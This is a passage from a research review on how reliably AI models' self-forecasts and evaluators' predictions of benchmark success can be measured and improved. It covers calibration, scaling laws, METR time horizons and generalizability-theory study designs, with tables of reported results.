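Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that effort ratings were less over-optimistic than confidence ratings. This result depends on how they turned ratings into probabilities, because an effort rating of 7 out of 10 does not correspond to any particular chance of success. An evaluator would need past results to convert it into a forecast. The conversion doesn't affect AUROC, so the evidence on discrimination is stronger than the evidence on over-optimism.

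A smaller test, which is closer to a true advance forecast, let the models decline hard items. In some conditions, they had to consider their confidence, effort or ability before deciding whether to answer. The table gives the percentage of attempted items that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Had to answer | Could pass | Considered confidence | Considered effort | Considered ability | Considered all three |
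|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 43.5 | 45.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 37.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 46.2 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 52.8 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 27.7 | 29.3 |

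Asking the models to consider effort instead of confidence raised Claude's score by 4.2 points and DeepSeek's by 1.2, but changed the other four models' scores by less than 1 point. Some of Claude's gain came from declining more items. If its answers would have been the same in every condition, the published scores imply that it declined about 33% of items after considering effort and 26% after considering confidence, and that it would have failed about 95% and 92% of those items, respectively. The effort question therefore seems to have made Claude more cautious and, at most, slightly better at choosing which items to decline.

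### What applies to forecasts made beforehand

| Study | When the model gave its judgement | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | After the answer | Answer prompt, then confidence prompt | Typical movement of 1.4 and 8.7 points |
| Kale | With the answer | Phrasing, on one scale | Correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Two ratings of the answer; one choice to answer or pass | Format | Rank correlations of −0.07 to 0.25 |
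| Karmakar and Chatterjee | After the answer | Phrasing and scale | Always overconfident; changes of 0.5 to 28 points |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | After the answer, except when models could pass | Numbers or words; quality rated | Agreement of 0.78 to 0.95 for confidence |

Crowding at the top of the scale and unreadable replies should affect advance forecasts too, because the model still has to turn a judgement into a number. Confidence stayed steady when answer prompts were reworded, but this is less likely to hold for advance forecasts. Xia and colleagues suggest that confidence stayed steady because the answer did, so the model was responding to nearly identical text each time. They also excluded wordings that changed the answer, which removed 12% to 36% of the prompts, depending on the dataset. An advance forecast is made before there is an answer, so the item's wording may affect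 it more, but it can't change merely because the model has sampled a different answer.

The closest thing to a self-forecast in their study is a classifier that estimates whether a model knows an answer from its internal state at the end of the question. Its estimates moved by about 2 to 4 points across the reworded answer prompts, compared with 1 to 2 points for stated confidence. This suggests judgements made before answering are somewhat less stable, though a trained classifier may behave differently from a forecast that the model states.

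Xia and colleagues also penalize methods whose confidence stays the same when the answer changes, and this classifier scored zero on that test. That would be a flaw in a method that checks finished answers, but an advance forecast can't depend on an answer that doesn't exist yet. In their simulation, a forecaster given only each question's difficulty had an AUROC of 0.83, which is the highest an advance forecast can reach when success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

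None of the five studies repeatedly sampled the same advance forecast under identical settings, so they don't show how much sampling alone changes a forecast. Analysing the five forecasts per item in *Blind Spots* separately, instead of averaging them, could provide an estimate.

### What averaging removes

Suppose an evaluator asks for a forecast in k wordings, n times each, and averages the answers. The remaining instability is

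[σ²(q) + σ²(iq)]/k + σ²(s)/(kn)

Repeating one wording reduces only the part of the instability that comes from sampling. The overconfident forecaster in the earlier invented example had an instability of 0.020 and an expected Brier score of 0.210. Suppose 0.004 of that instability comes from shifts between wordings, 0.010 from reordering and 0.006 from sampling.

| Forecasts averaged for each item | Instability | Expected Brier score |
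|---|---|---|
| One | 0.020 | 0.210 |
| Five in the same wording | 0.015 | 0.205 |
| One in each of five wordings | 0.004 | 0.194 |
| One in each of unlimited wordings | 0 | 0.190 |

Using five wordings removes most of the instability without increasing the number of requests. But averaging across them can't reduce the score below 0.190, because the bias and the misjudgement of individual items are the same in every wording. A shared bias can be large. Averaging Gemma's results from the two phrasings that Karmakar and Chatterjee used would still leave it overconfident by about 78 points.

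Some evidence suggests a common cause inside the models. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced which internal components raised two small models' confidence in wrong answers. In Qwen2.5-3B, 8 of the 10 most influential components on one set of factual questions were also in the top ten on two other sets. Adjusting the top ten while the model stated its confidence lowered its calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11 on the first set. The experiments did not test whether the influential components also stay similar when the request for confidence is reworded.

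Averaging ratings of different qualities is riskier than averaging answers to rewordings of one question. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues took a plain average of all seven ratings, AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.12 compared with confidence alone, because the average gave uninformative ratings as much weight as useful ones. Statistical models that learned the weights from past results raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.17.

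Past results can also be used to correct a common bias, but they can't fix a poor ranking. After Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated stated confidence, it had a calibration error of 0.03, about half that of a score based on how often ten sampled answers agreed. Its Brier score was still worse (0.171 compared with 0.147) because the recalibrated confidence stayed close to the average success rate and separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

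## What makes an evaluator's forecasts unreliable?

Different facets threaten an evaluator's forecasts, depending on what the evaluator wants to predict.

| Forecast | Usual basis | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model will solve a given item | The model's results on other items | Items from an unfamiliar task; run noise |
| What a model will score on a new benchmark | A description of the benchmark | Differences between tasks; choice of prompt and scaffold |
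| What a larger or later model will score | Results of smaller or earlier models | Luck in training; choice of items; changes to the test |

### Success on an item

Evaluators usually forecast success on individual test items with a trained predictor, often called an *assessor*. They run the language model on thousands of items, record which ones it solves, and describe each item in numbers. They then train a classifier to estimate the chance of success from those numbers. The classifier can forecast success on new items without running the model, but each model normally needs its own classifier.

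In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate what 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks demand, using 18 scales such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and volume of work. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

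They used these ratings to train a predictor for each of 15 models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. For comparison, they trained one predictor on *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent a text) and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to predict success from the question. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted towards the more accurate models, with calibration error in brackets.

| Items to forecast | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
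|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the predictor based on demand ratings ranked items no better than Llama did, but it took four seconds to train and Llama took 300 hours. It did better on unfamiliar items, where the other methods lost much more accuracy.

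The embeddings' AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.48, slightly below chance, and 0.39 for Llama-3.1-405B. The testing method may be partly responsible. A predictor that has learned nothing useful will forecast roughly the average success rate in its training data. Withholding an easy benchmark lowers that average, so the easy items get low forecasts, and withholding a hard benchmark does the opposite. If the AUROC pools all the withheld benchmarks, these forecasts will rank them in the wrong order.

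Even the demand ratings worked less well for reasoning models, which are now the most relevant kind. AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the 63 tasks in their collection cover too few combinations of demands. The collection also has few items hard enough to defeat strong models, so there are few failures to learn from.

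### Ranking items within one benchmark

The AUROC of 0.84 pools 63 tasks, so part of it comes from distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) provides a stricter test by training and testing predictors on MMLU-Pro alone. The study combined four ways of turning text into numbers with three classifiers and applied each combination to 41 models. Most of the 492 pairs of model and predictor had an AUROC close to chance, and only a few were near 0.7.

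Embeddings reached 0.81 across many tasks but seldom 0.7 within one benchmark, even though *PredictaBoard* included a newer type of embedding. Differences between the models used in the two studies may explain some of the gap, but much of the higher figure probably reflects differences between tasks.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured how much work a user could safely delegate. They set a required success rate and found the largest share of items a predictor could accept while still meeting it. The best model answered 75% of MMLU-Pro items correctly, so a requirement of 80% was fairly easy to meet. The share of accepted items fell sharply at 90% and was close to zero for requirements above 95%.

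The accepted shares were lower on BIG-Bench Hard, which the predictors had not trained on, and different pairs ranked highest. An evaluator who chooses a predictor by its results on familiar items may therefore choose the wrong one for unfamiliar items.

Neither study collected self-forecasts on the same items, so we can't directly compare the results with the AUROCs of about 0.6 that models achieved on software problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a study by Schellaert and colleagues in which trained predictors did better than models' own confidence on more than 100 tasks, though the predictors had the advantage of learning from the model's past results. People seem to be poor at this kind of forecast. In another study cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues, people only slightly beat random guessing when predicting whether GPT-4 would succeed.

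### The score on a new benchmark

Before a benchmark exists, an evaluator has only a plan to forecast from. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tested whether language models can forecast scores from descriptions alone. They collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o and converted them to a scale from 0 to 100. For each score, a language model described the test, including the question type, data source and prompting method, but not the benchmark's name or results.

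| Forecaster | Average error, 2023–2024 results | Average error, 2025 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.7 points | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Scores of benchmarks with similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Average score for every benchmark | 21.4 | 23.0 |

GPT-5's error was about a third lower than that of the constant forecast, which is a demanding baseline because it uses the average of the scores being predicted. Using the scores of similar benchmarks helped only a little, so benchmarks that sound alike can differ greatly in difficulty.

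Most of GPT-5's forecasting error must come from the task facet. Messing's standard error for a 200-item test was only 6.0 points, even with the effects of wording included. If every published score had a standard error that large and GPT-5's errors followed a normal distribution, removing all of the measurement error would lower GPT-5's average error only from 14.7 to about 13.9 points. Repeating the tests would therefore do little to improve these forecasts, and a forecaster would need to know more about the benchmark.

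GPT-5 could have remembered some of the published scores. To check, Park and colleagues had it forecast 79 results from newly released papers before outside search engines had indexed them. Its average error was 15.0 points, compared with 25.5 for the constant forecast, so memory can't explain most of GPT-5's advantage. In a small pilot, seven doctoral students who read the same kind of description had an average error of 19.6 points, and GPT-5 did better on the same items.

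The largest errors often involved benchmarks whose items require several steps that build on each other. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time will complete all ten only about 35% of the time if errors at each step are independent, so a forecaster who considers each step separately will be far too optimistic. Uncertainty about how well a model could do by guessing was another common cause of large errors.

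Ranking tests by difficulty was easier than predicting exact scores. When GPT-5 compared two parts of the same benchmark under otherwise identical settings, it usually identified the harder one, and did so more often when their actual scores were far apart. This could help a researcher choose which of several planned tests to build first.

It is less clear how well the method would work for current models, because all the scores were from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The descriptions also came from finished papers, which contain details that an early plan would lack.

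### From small models to large ones

Developers train small models to forecast how a larger one will score, because training the large one is expensive. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used 465 models and 30 benchmarks to study when this works. They tested two kinds of forecast:

- *Ranking training data.* Developers train small models on different datasets and assume that the best dataset will also be best for a large model. *Decision accuracy* is the share of pairs of datasets that the small and large models rank in the same order.
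- *Predicting a score.* Developers fit a curve, called a *scaling law*, to the results of small models and extend it to a larger one. The error is the gap between the predicted and actual scores, divided by the actual score.

A model's score fluctuates during training, even near the end. Over the last 30 *checkpoints* (saved copies) of models with a billion parameters, accuracy on the science benchmark ARC Challenge varied by 1.7 points. Heineman and colleagues define *noise* as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its final checkpoints, divided by their average. They define *signal* as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the models' average score.

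Suppose 25 small models average 40% on a benchmark, their scores span 12 points, and the scores of each model's final checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Signal is 12/40 = 0.30, noise is 0.6/40 = 0.015, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20. If the models' scores are normally distributed, a range of 12 points among 25 models implies a standard deviation of about 3 points. Checkpoint noise would then be about 4% of the variance between scores, so Eρ² would be about 0.96 if checkpoints were the only source of error.

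Checkpoint noise is separate from variation due to seeds, wording, items and tasks, because each checkpoint is a slightly different model. Running one checkpoint many times would not reveal it. Heineman and colleagues tested whether checkpoint noise could be used to estimate how much scores vary by chance between training runs. They trained ten models from different starting weights and ten on the same data in different orders. Scores on benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also varied more between these models, so developers can estimate this chance variation without repeating the training.

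Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone had much relationship with it. Scores are of little use unless the spread between them is larger than the fluctuation in each score.

When scaling laws were used to predict a large model's scores, the prediction error tended to be larger on benchmarks where those scores were noisier. The correlation was 0.65 across 30 benchmarks, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.82, so the relationship is real but its strength is uncertain. The predictions were off by only 2–3% on four benchmarks, but on the noisier of these, an error that small could have been luck.

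Heineman and colleagues then tested three ways to improve the forecasts.

| Change | Decision accuracy | Scaling-law forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only subtasks with a high signal-to-noise ratio | Up 2.6 points on MMLU and 5 on AutoBencher | Less noise in the large model's score |
| Average the scores of each model's final checkpoints | Up from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average of all benchmarks | Lower error on 20 of 30 benchmarks |
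| Measure the probability given to the correct answer | Higher on 90% of benchmarks | Lower error on 73% of benchmarks |

Using only 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects gave better decisions than using the full benchmark. Heineman and colleagues suspect that a low ratio indicates poor-quality items. Of the 20 subjects with labelling errors in at least 5% of their items, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Chance would produce an overlap of about seven, so this is weak evidence. Removing subjects also narrows the universe of generalization, since a good forecast for 16 subjects may be a poor guide to the other 41.

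Averaging checkpoints usually raised decision accuracy on individual benchmarks by less than a point. Replacing right-or-wrong scoring with *bits per byte* had a much larger effect, especially on benchmarks that small models almost always fail. Bits per byte is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length. It can show progress before a model gets anything right. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva MATH, it raised decision accuracy from 51%, close to chance, to 90%.

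A developer who forecasts bits per byte perfectly still has to work out how often the larger model will solve the items, because bits per byte isn't a success rate. Using bits per byte also made some predictions worse. On the reading benchmark SQuAD, for example, the scaling-law error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

### Forecasting scores that start near zero

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to forecast the success rate itself when small models score near zero. They gave the models hints, such as part of a worked solution, so that even weak models solved some items. They then fitted one curve to model size and amount of help together, and used it to forecast a larger model's score with no help.

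Forecasts based on hints had a median error of 4.3 percentage points across several model families and three benchmarks, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law. The standard method can fail badly when there is almost no trend to extend. It predicted from the two smallest Qwen2.5 models that the 32-billion-parameter model would solve nearly 100% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but the model solved 12%. The forecast based on hints was 3 points off.

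These forecasts remained sensitive to chance differences between training runs. For the Delphi family, the average error was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged results from several training runs at most model sizes, and 10.2 points when they used one run at each size. Each model attempted every mathematics problem 64 times without hints, so chance variation in the test itself can explain little of this difference.

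The method needs benchmarks with worked solutions. Delphi was also the only model family designed for studying the effects of scale. Models within the other families may differ in more than size, so van Adrichem and colleagues could not tell how much of the remaining error came from their method.

### Trends across model generations

Forecasts for later models often rely on the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to complete the software tasks that the model solves half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially, which makes it tempting to extrapolate the trend.

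The slope depends on which items METR uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an update that increased the number of items from 170 to 228 and changed or removed some of the old ones. METR then measured 14 models again.

| Model | Horizon, old items | Horizon, new items | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
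| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Older models now appeared weaker and newer ones stronger, though the models themselves were the same, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR also changed its testing software, but on the new items this made almost no difference to the results of the three models it checked. METR attributes the shifts in its estimates mainly to the items and to random variation between runs.

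The new doubling time is within the old 95% interval, but this offers limited reassurance because, as METR points out, the interval allows for a completely new set of items, whereas the two sets overlap considerably. METR thinks the new items probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

Changing the items can move a long-range forecast by more than six months. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to estimate when models will handle items that take a person a month of work (167 hours). Its uncertainty bands come from resampling the models and leave out uncertainty about the items. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon, the estimated wait is about 850 days with the old items and doubling time, and about 650 days with the new ones.

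A trend that fits past results well may not continue on longer items. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data with a curve that lets difficulty rise unevenly with human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer items were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Among items longer than those in METR's collection, difficulty could again rise slowly, or it could rise steeply. METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 items of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

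Human time is also a limited guide to how hard an individual item is for a model. If it captured everything that made an item hard for a given model, repeated runs would all have the same result in about 60% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian found that they did in 83% of cases. Many items are therefore consistently easier or harder for a model than human time suggests, which a forecaster who knows only the human time will miss. Nguyen and Fithian also cite studies in which human time poorly predicted success in video understanding and in a broad range of paid work, so a trend found in software tasks may not apply elsewhere.

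Even so, their results support METR's broad picture of progress. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time, and rescaled the estimates, their plot was almost identical to METR's.

### Did the model change, or only the test?

A forecast for a later model can miss because the model is better or worse than expected, or because the new test differs from the old one. If F is the forecast and S is a score, the miss is

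S(new model, new test) − F = [S(new model, old test) − F] + [S(new model, new test) − S(new model, old test)]

The bracket containing F is the error about the model, and the other is the effect of changing the test. Run noise affects both.

A forecast can misjudge a model's ability when the model was trained with a new method. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training in step-by-step reasoning improved logic and mathematics even in fairly small models. A forecast based on the size of earlier models would therefore underestimate a reasoning model's mathematics score, even if the test stayed the same.

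In other cases, only the calculation changes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on those of earlier models. An evaluator can remove this kind of difference by recalculating all the old scores with the new method.

New test items are harder to adjust for. The evaluator could give the new model the old test, but this reveals little if the model solves nearly everything on it. The alternative is to give older models the new test and assume that the new model's score would shift between the two tests by the same amount as theirs.

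METR's update shows why that assumption is risky. Suppose an evaluator used the old items to forecast a horizon of 240 minutes, then measured 360 minutes on the new items. Adjusting the forecast by GPT-5's shift of 55% gives 372 minutes, which is close to the measured horizon. Adjusting it by Opus 4.5's shift of 11% gives only 266 minutes, so the new model would have beaten the adjusted forecast by 35%. Because the shift differs so much between models, the evaluator would need to measure several recent ones on both sets of items before deciding whether the forecast was wrong.

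## Which design changes would make forecasts more reliable?

An evaluator whose forecasts are unreliable can change the forecasting method or the test. Running the model ten times on each bug gives a more precise estimate of its overconfidence but does not reduce that overconfidence.

| Fault | Remedy | What improves |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in single runs | Repeat each item | Measurement, and any forecast based on the item's past runs |
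| Results from one prompt wording | Use several wordings | Measurement |
| Items of similar difficulty | Use a wider range | Measurement |
| Results from one task | Add tasks | Measurement, and any predictor or correction learned from the results |
| Forecasts that change on a second request | Ask several times, in several wordings, and average | Forecast |
| Steady overconfidence | Recalibrate or train | Forecast |
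| Poor ranking of items | Give the forecaster new information | Forecast |

### Better forecasts

Recalibration is the easiest way to correct consistent overconfidence. A common method, Platt scaling, converts each forecast to log-odds, multiplies it by *a* and adds *b*, using the values of *a* and *b* that best fit past outcomes. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is −1, a forecast of 90% becomes 52% and a forecast of 60% becomes 31%.

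Zhao and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the stated confidence of two small models. Across four combinations of model and dataset, calibration error fell from 0.18–0.57 to 0.01–0.04. They fitted each correction on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, which is the easiest case. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that corrections for mathematics questions transfer unevenly between datasets and models, so a correction that transfers from one to another may fail in the reverse direction.

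Correcting forecasts for overconfidence works better when the overconfidence is measured on more tasks. Suppose a model's overconfidence averages 20 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks. Without correction, its forecast for a new task is typically off by 22 points. Subtracting the overconfidence measured on one other task lowers this error to 14 points, and subtracting the average from 20 tasks lowers it to 10. If the average overconfidence were only 5 points, the one-task correction would raise the typical error from 11 points to 14.

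Platt scaling keeps forecasts in the same order when its slope, *a*, is positive, so it can't improve discrimination in those cases. The slope was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). To rank items better, the forecaster needs new information, such as the average answer of many models, as in Moran and Whiting's tests. Training on outcomes can also help.

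Averaging repeated forecasts helps when they are unstable. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews research on people that supports this. Vul and Pashler found in 2008 that the average of two estimates from one person was more accurate than a single estimate. A year later, Herzog and Hertwig found that the average improved if people assumed their first estimate was wrong before making the second. An evaluator could tell a model to make the same assumption, though this might also make the model less confident in good forecasts.

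Rewording a request can shift a model's stated confidence enough to change decisions based on it. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), switching between equivalent prompts moved confidence across a threshold of 0.8 for 4.0% to 9.1% of trivia answers, even though the answers themselves were held fixed. The study also found limits to averaging. Blending two confidence signals improved DeepSeek's Brier score but worsened most of Claude Sonnet's results, and neither change was statistically clear. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors, all three extra answers repeated the same wrong answer.

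### Better measurements

Repeated runs show which results depend on luck. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two models attempted 79 cybersecurity items several times. One model had mixed results on 57% of the items and the other on 49%. A single run would have recorded each mixed item as either a success or a failure.

Repeated runs also improve forecasts made by an evaluator from past results. If run noise is 0.10, using an item's success rate in *k* earlier runs as the forecast gives an expected Brier score of 0.10 + 0.10/*k*, which is 0.20 after one run and 0.11 after ten. A model's self-forecast doesn't change unless the model sees those results.

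Repeated runs matter less when comparing two forecasters on the same outcomes. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark on the value of searching for information, splits the expected Brier score into forecast error and outcome variance. The outcome variance is the same for both forecasters, so it cancels out of the difference between their expected scores. For an item with a success rate of 0.7, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.6 have expected scores of 0.21 and 0.22, and the difference of 0.01 comes entirely from forecast error. The worse forecast still scores better whenever the run fails, which happens 30% of the time, so the comparison needs many items.

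A wider range of difficulty raises the AUROC ceiling, but the range should match the work users will delegate.

Evaluators should also check for grading errors, which repeated runs can't correct. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that removing items with known grading errors from τ-bench improved predictability scores for almost every agent. An agent that confidently solves an item looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Suppose a model solves 95% of items and forecasts 95% for each, but 5% of the answer keys reject correct answers. Its measured success rate is about 90%, so it appears 5 points overconfident.

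New prompt wordings can also break the scoring. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small models to reason before answering science questions, average accuracy fell from 80% to 14%, because the scoring program read only the first character of each reply. Searching the same replies for the final answer raised accuracy to 76%. An evaluator who missed this would have attributed to prompt wording a drop caused mostly by the scoring program.

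### Why more items may not help

Adding similar items to a benchmark may do little for reliability, though it is often the easiest way to enlarge one. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied generalizability theory to 22 agent benchmarks. Nine came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which has results for 54 models and 13 scaffolds on 1,117 items, although most combinations are missing. The other 13 came from the Harbor Index, a small collection of difficult items, and served only to check the results about combining benchmarks.

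The study estimated Eρ² for two objects of measurement, the underlying model (averaged over scaffolds) and the *system* (one model in one scaffold). The table covers the nine leaderboard benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Items | Scaffolds | Eρ², systems | Eρ², models | Eρ², models, unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
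| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |

Every benchmark ranks systems reliably (0.935 to 0.994), but the reliability of model rankings varies from 0.148 to 0.841. If a scaffold suits one model better than another, the advantage counts as signal when ranking systems but as error when ranking models. The number of items explains little of the variation in reliability for models. Online-Mind2Web has the lowest reliability with 300 items, while CORE-Bench Hard has the highest with 45.

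For one benchmark with nᵢ items and n_a scaffolds, the coefficient for models is

Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mi)/nᵢ + σ²(ma)/n_a + σ²(e)/(nᵢn_a)]

Here m is the model, i the item and a the scaffold, and e is everything left over, including run noise. As the number of items grows, both terms divided by nᵢ shrink to zero, which leaves a ceiling of

σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(ma)/n_a]

On τ-bench Airline, unlimited items would raise Eρ² from 0.572 to a ceiling of 0.669, the largest gain among the nine benchmarks. Only more scaffolds can raise this ceiling. At 0.669, the remaining scaffold error is about half as large as the signal. Going from three scaffolds to six would halve that error and raise the ceiling to about 0.80. By the same calculation, Online-Mind2Web would need more than 30 scaffolds to reach a ceiling of 0.75.

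A ranking meant to hold across different kinds of work has another source of error, because some models are unusually good at particular tasks. With n_t tasks, the ceiling becomes

σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mt)/n_t + σ²(ma)/n_a + σ²(mta)/(n_tn_a)]

where t is the task. Putting the study's average estimates into this formula gives approximate ceilings for unlimited items.

| | One scaffold | Three scaffolds |
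|---|---|---|
| One task | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Nine tasks | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of items over all nine benchmarks, instead of one, would raise Eρ² from about 0.44 to 0.75. Both values are close to the ceilings for one scaffold, so most of the gain comes from averaging over tasks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* is consistent with this, since the model × benchmark interaction made up about 59% of its random variance.

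Three decimal places overstate the precision of the coefficients, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For example, the estimated reliability between two scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The coefficients apply to log-odds. The data had too few repeated runs to separate run noise from the highest-order interaction.

The study didn't collect forecasts, but it has two implications for testing them. First, a forecast should name the scaffold. There was an 84% probability that success on particular items varied more with the scaffold than with the model, so a forecast that names only the model leaves out much of what decides the result. Second, a forecast of 70% is a claim about the level of a score, so checking it requires a benchmark that measures levels reliably, not just rankings. Φ, the coefficient for score levels, was lower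 than Eρ², the coefficient for rankings, on all nine benchmarks and close to zero on several.

### How to spend 1,000 runs

The usual D-study calculation also works for forecasts if the score is forecast minus outcome, whose average is the model's overconfidence. Suppose this difference has variance components of 0.010 for task, 0.060 for item, 0.002 for elicitation wording and 0.100 for run. These values are invented. With n_t tasks, nᵢ items per task, n_q elicitation wordings and n_r runs per item, the squared standard error of average overconfidence is

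0.010/n_t + 0.060/(n_tnᵢ) + 0.002/n_q + 0.100/(n_tnᵢn_r)

Each design in the table uses 1,000 runs. The last column is the standard error of overconfidence on one particular item.

| Design | Average overconfidence | One item's overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| One task, 1,000 items, one run each, one wording | 0.110 | 0.32 |
| One task, 100 items, ten runs each, one wording | 0.113 | 0.11 |
| 20 tasks, 50 items each, one run each, five wordings | 0.033 | 0.32 |
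| 20 tasks, five items each, ten runs each, five wordings | 0.040 | 0.10 |

With one task, differences between tasks contribute about 80% of the squared error, and adding items or runs would not reduce that part. Spreading 100 runs over 20 tasks and five wordings, with one run on each of five items per task, would give a standard error of 0.050, less than half the standard error from 1,000 runs on one task. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 items as independent would report a standard error of 0.013. That figure is right for this task and this elicitation wording, but far too small for a claim about the model in general.

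Forecasts for single items need a different design. The squared standard error for one item is 0.002/n_q + 0.100/n_r, so results from other items and tasks don't reduce it. After one run, the standard error is 0.32, which is too large to distinguish a good forecast of 80% from a very bad one. Ten runs lower it to about 0.10, and reaching 0.05 would take about 48 runs with five wordings.

The design in the last row is a good compromise because it measures single items as well as any other design and raises the standard error of the average only from 0.033 to 0.040. The calculation assumes that a model repeats its forecast exactly when asked again in the same wording, and that each wording shifts every forecast by the same amount. A real study would have to check both assumptions.

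### A complete study

No published study seems to cross forecasts and outcomes over seeds, wordings, items and tasks at once, but a few include much of this design. *Blind Spots* comes closest for advance forecasts. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes how to split variance by domain, object, item and seed, but for models' reports about their own computation.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They ran each of 12 versions of the labelling task three times, producing nearly 756,000 labels of each kind. The margin of error for the share of tweets labelled offensive was 1.5 points from sampling tweets alone. It rose to 1.6 points with run noise included, and to 11.1 when the choice of task version was added. Repeating only one version would have left out nearly all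 of that uncertainty.

| Study | What it varies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *Blind Spots* | Items, runs, repeated forecasts, two tasks | Item wording and elicitation wording |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee | Items, five tasks, five item wordings, two elicitation wordings | Repeated runs; forecasts before the answer |
| *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* | Domains, objects, items, seeds | Wording; forecasts of success |
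| Reiter and colleagues | Models, items, runs, task versions | Forecasts before the answer |

A complete study could use the following numbers for each model.

| Facet | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 20, covering the kinds of work the forecasts are for |
| Items | 25 per task |
| Item wordings | Four per item, based on real requests where possible |
| Runs | Two of each item in each wording |
| Elicitation wordings | Five, all asking for a probability |
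| Repeated forecasts | Two for each combination of item, item wording and elicitation wording |

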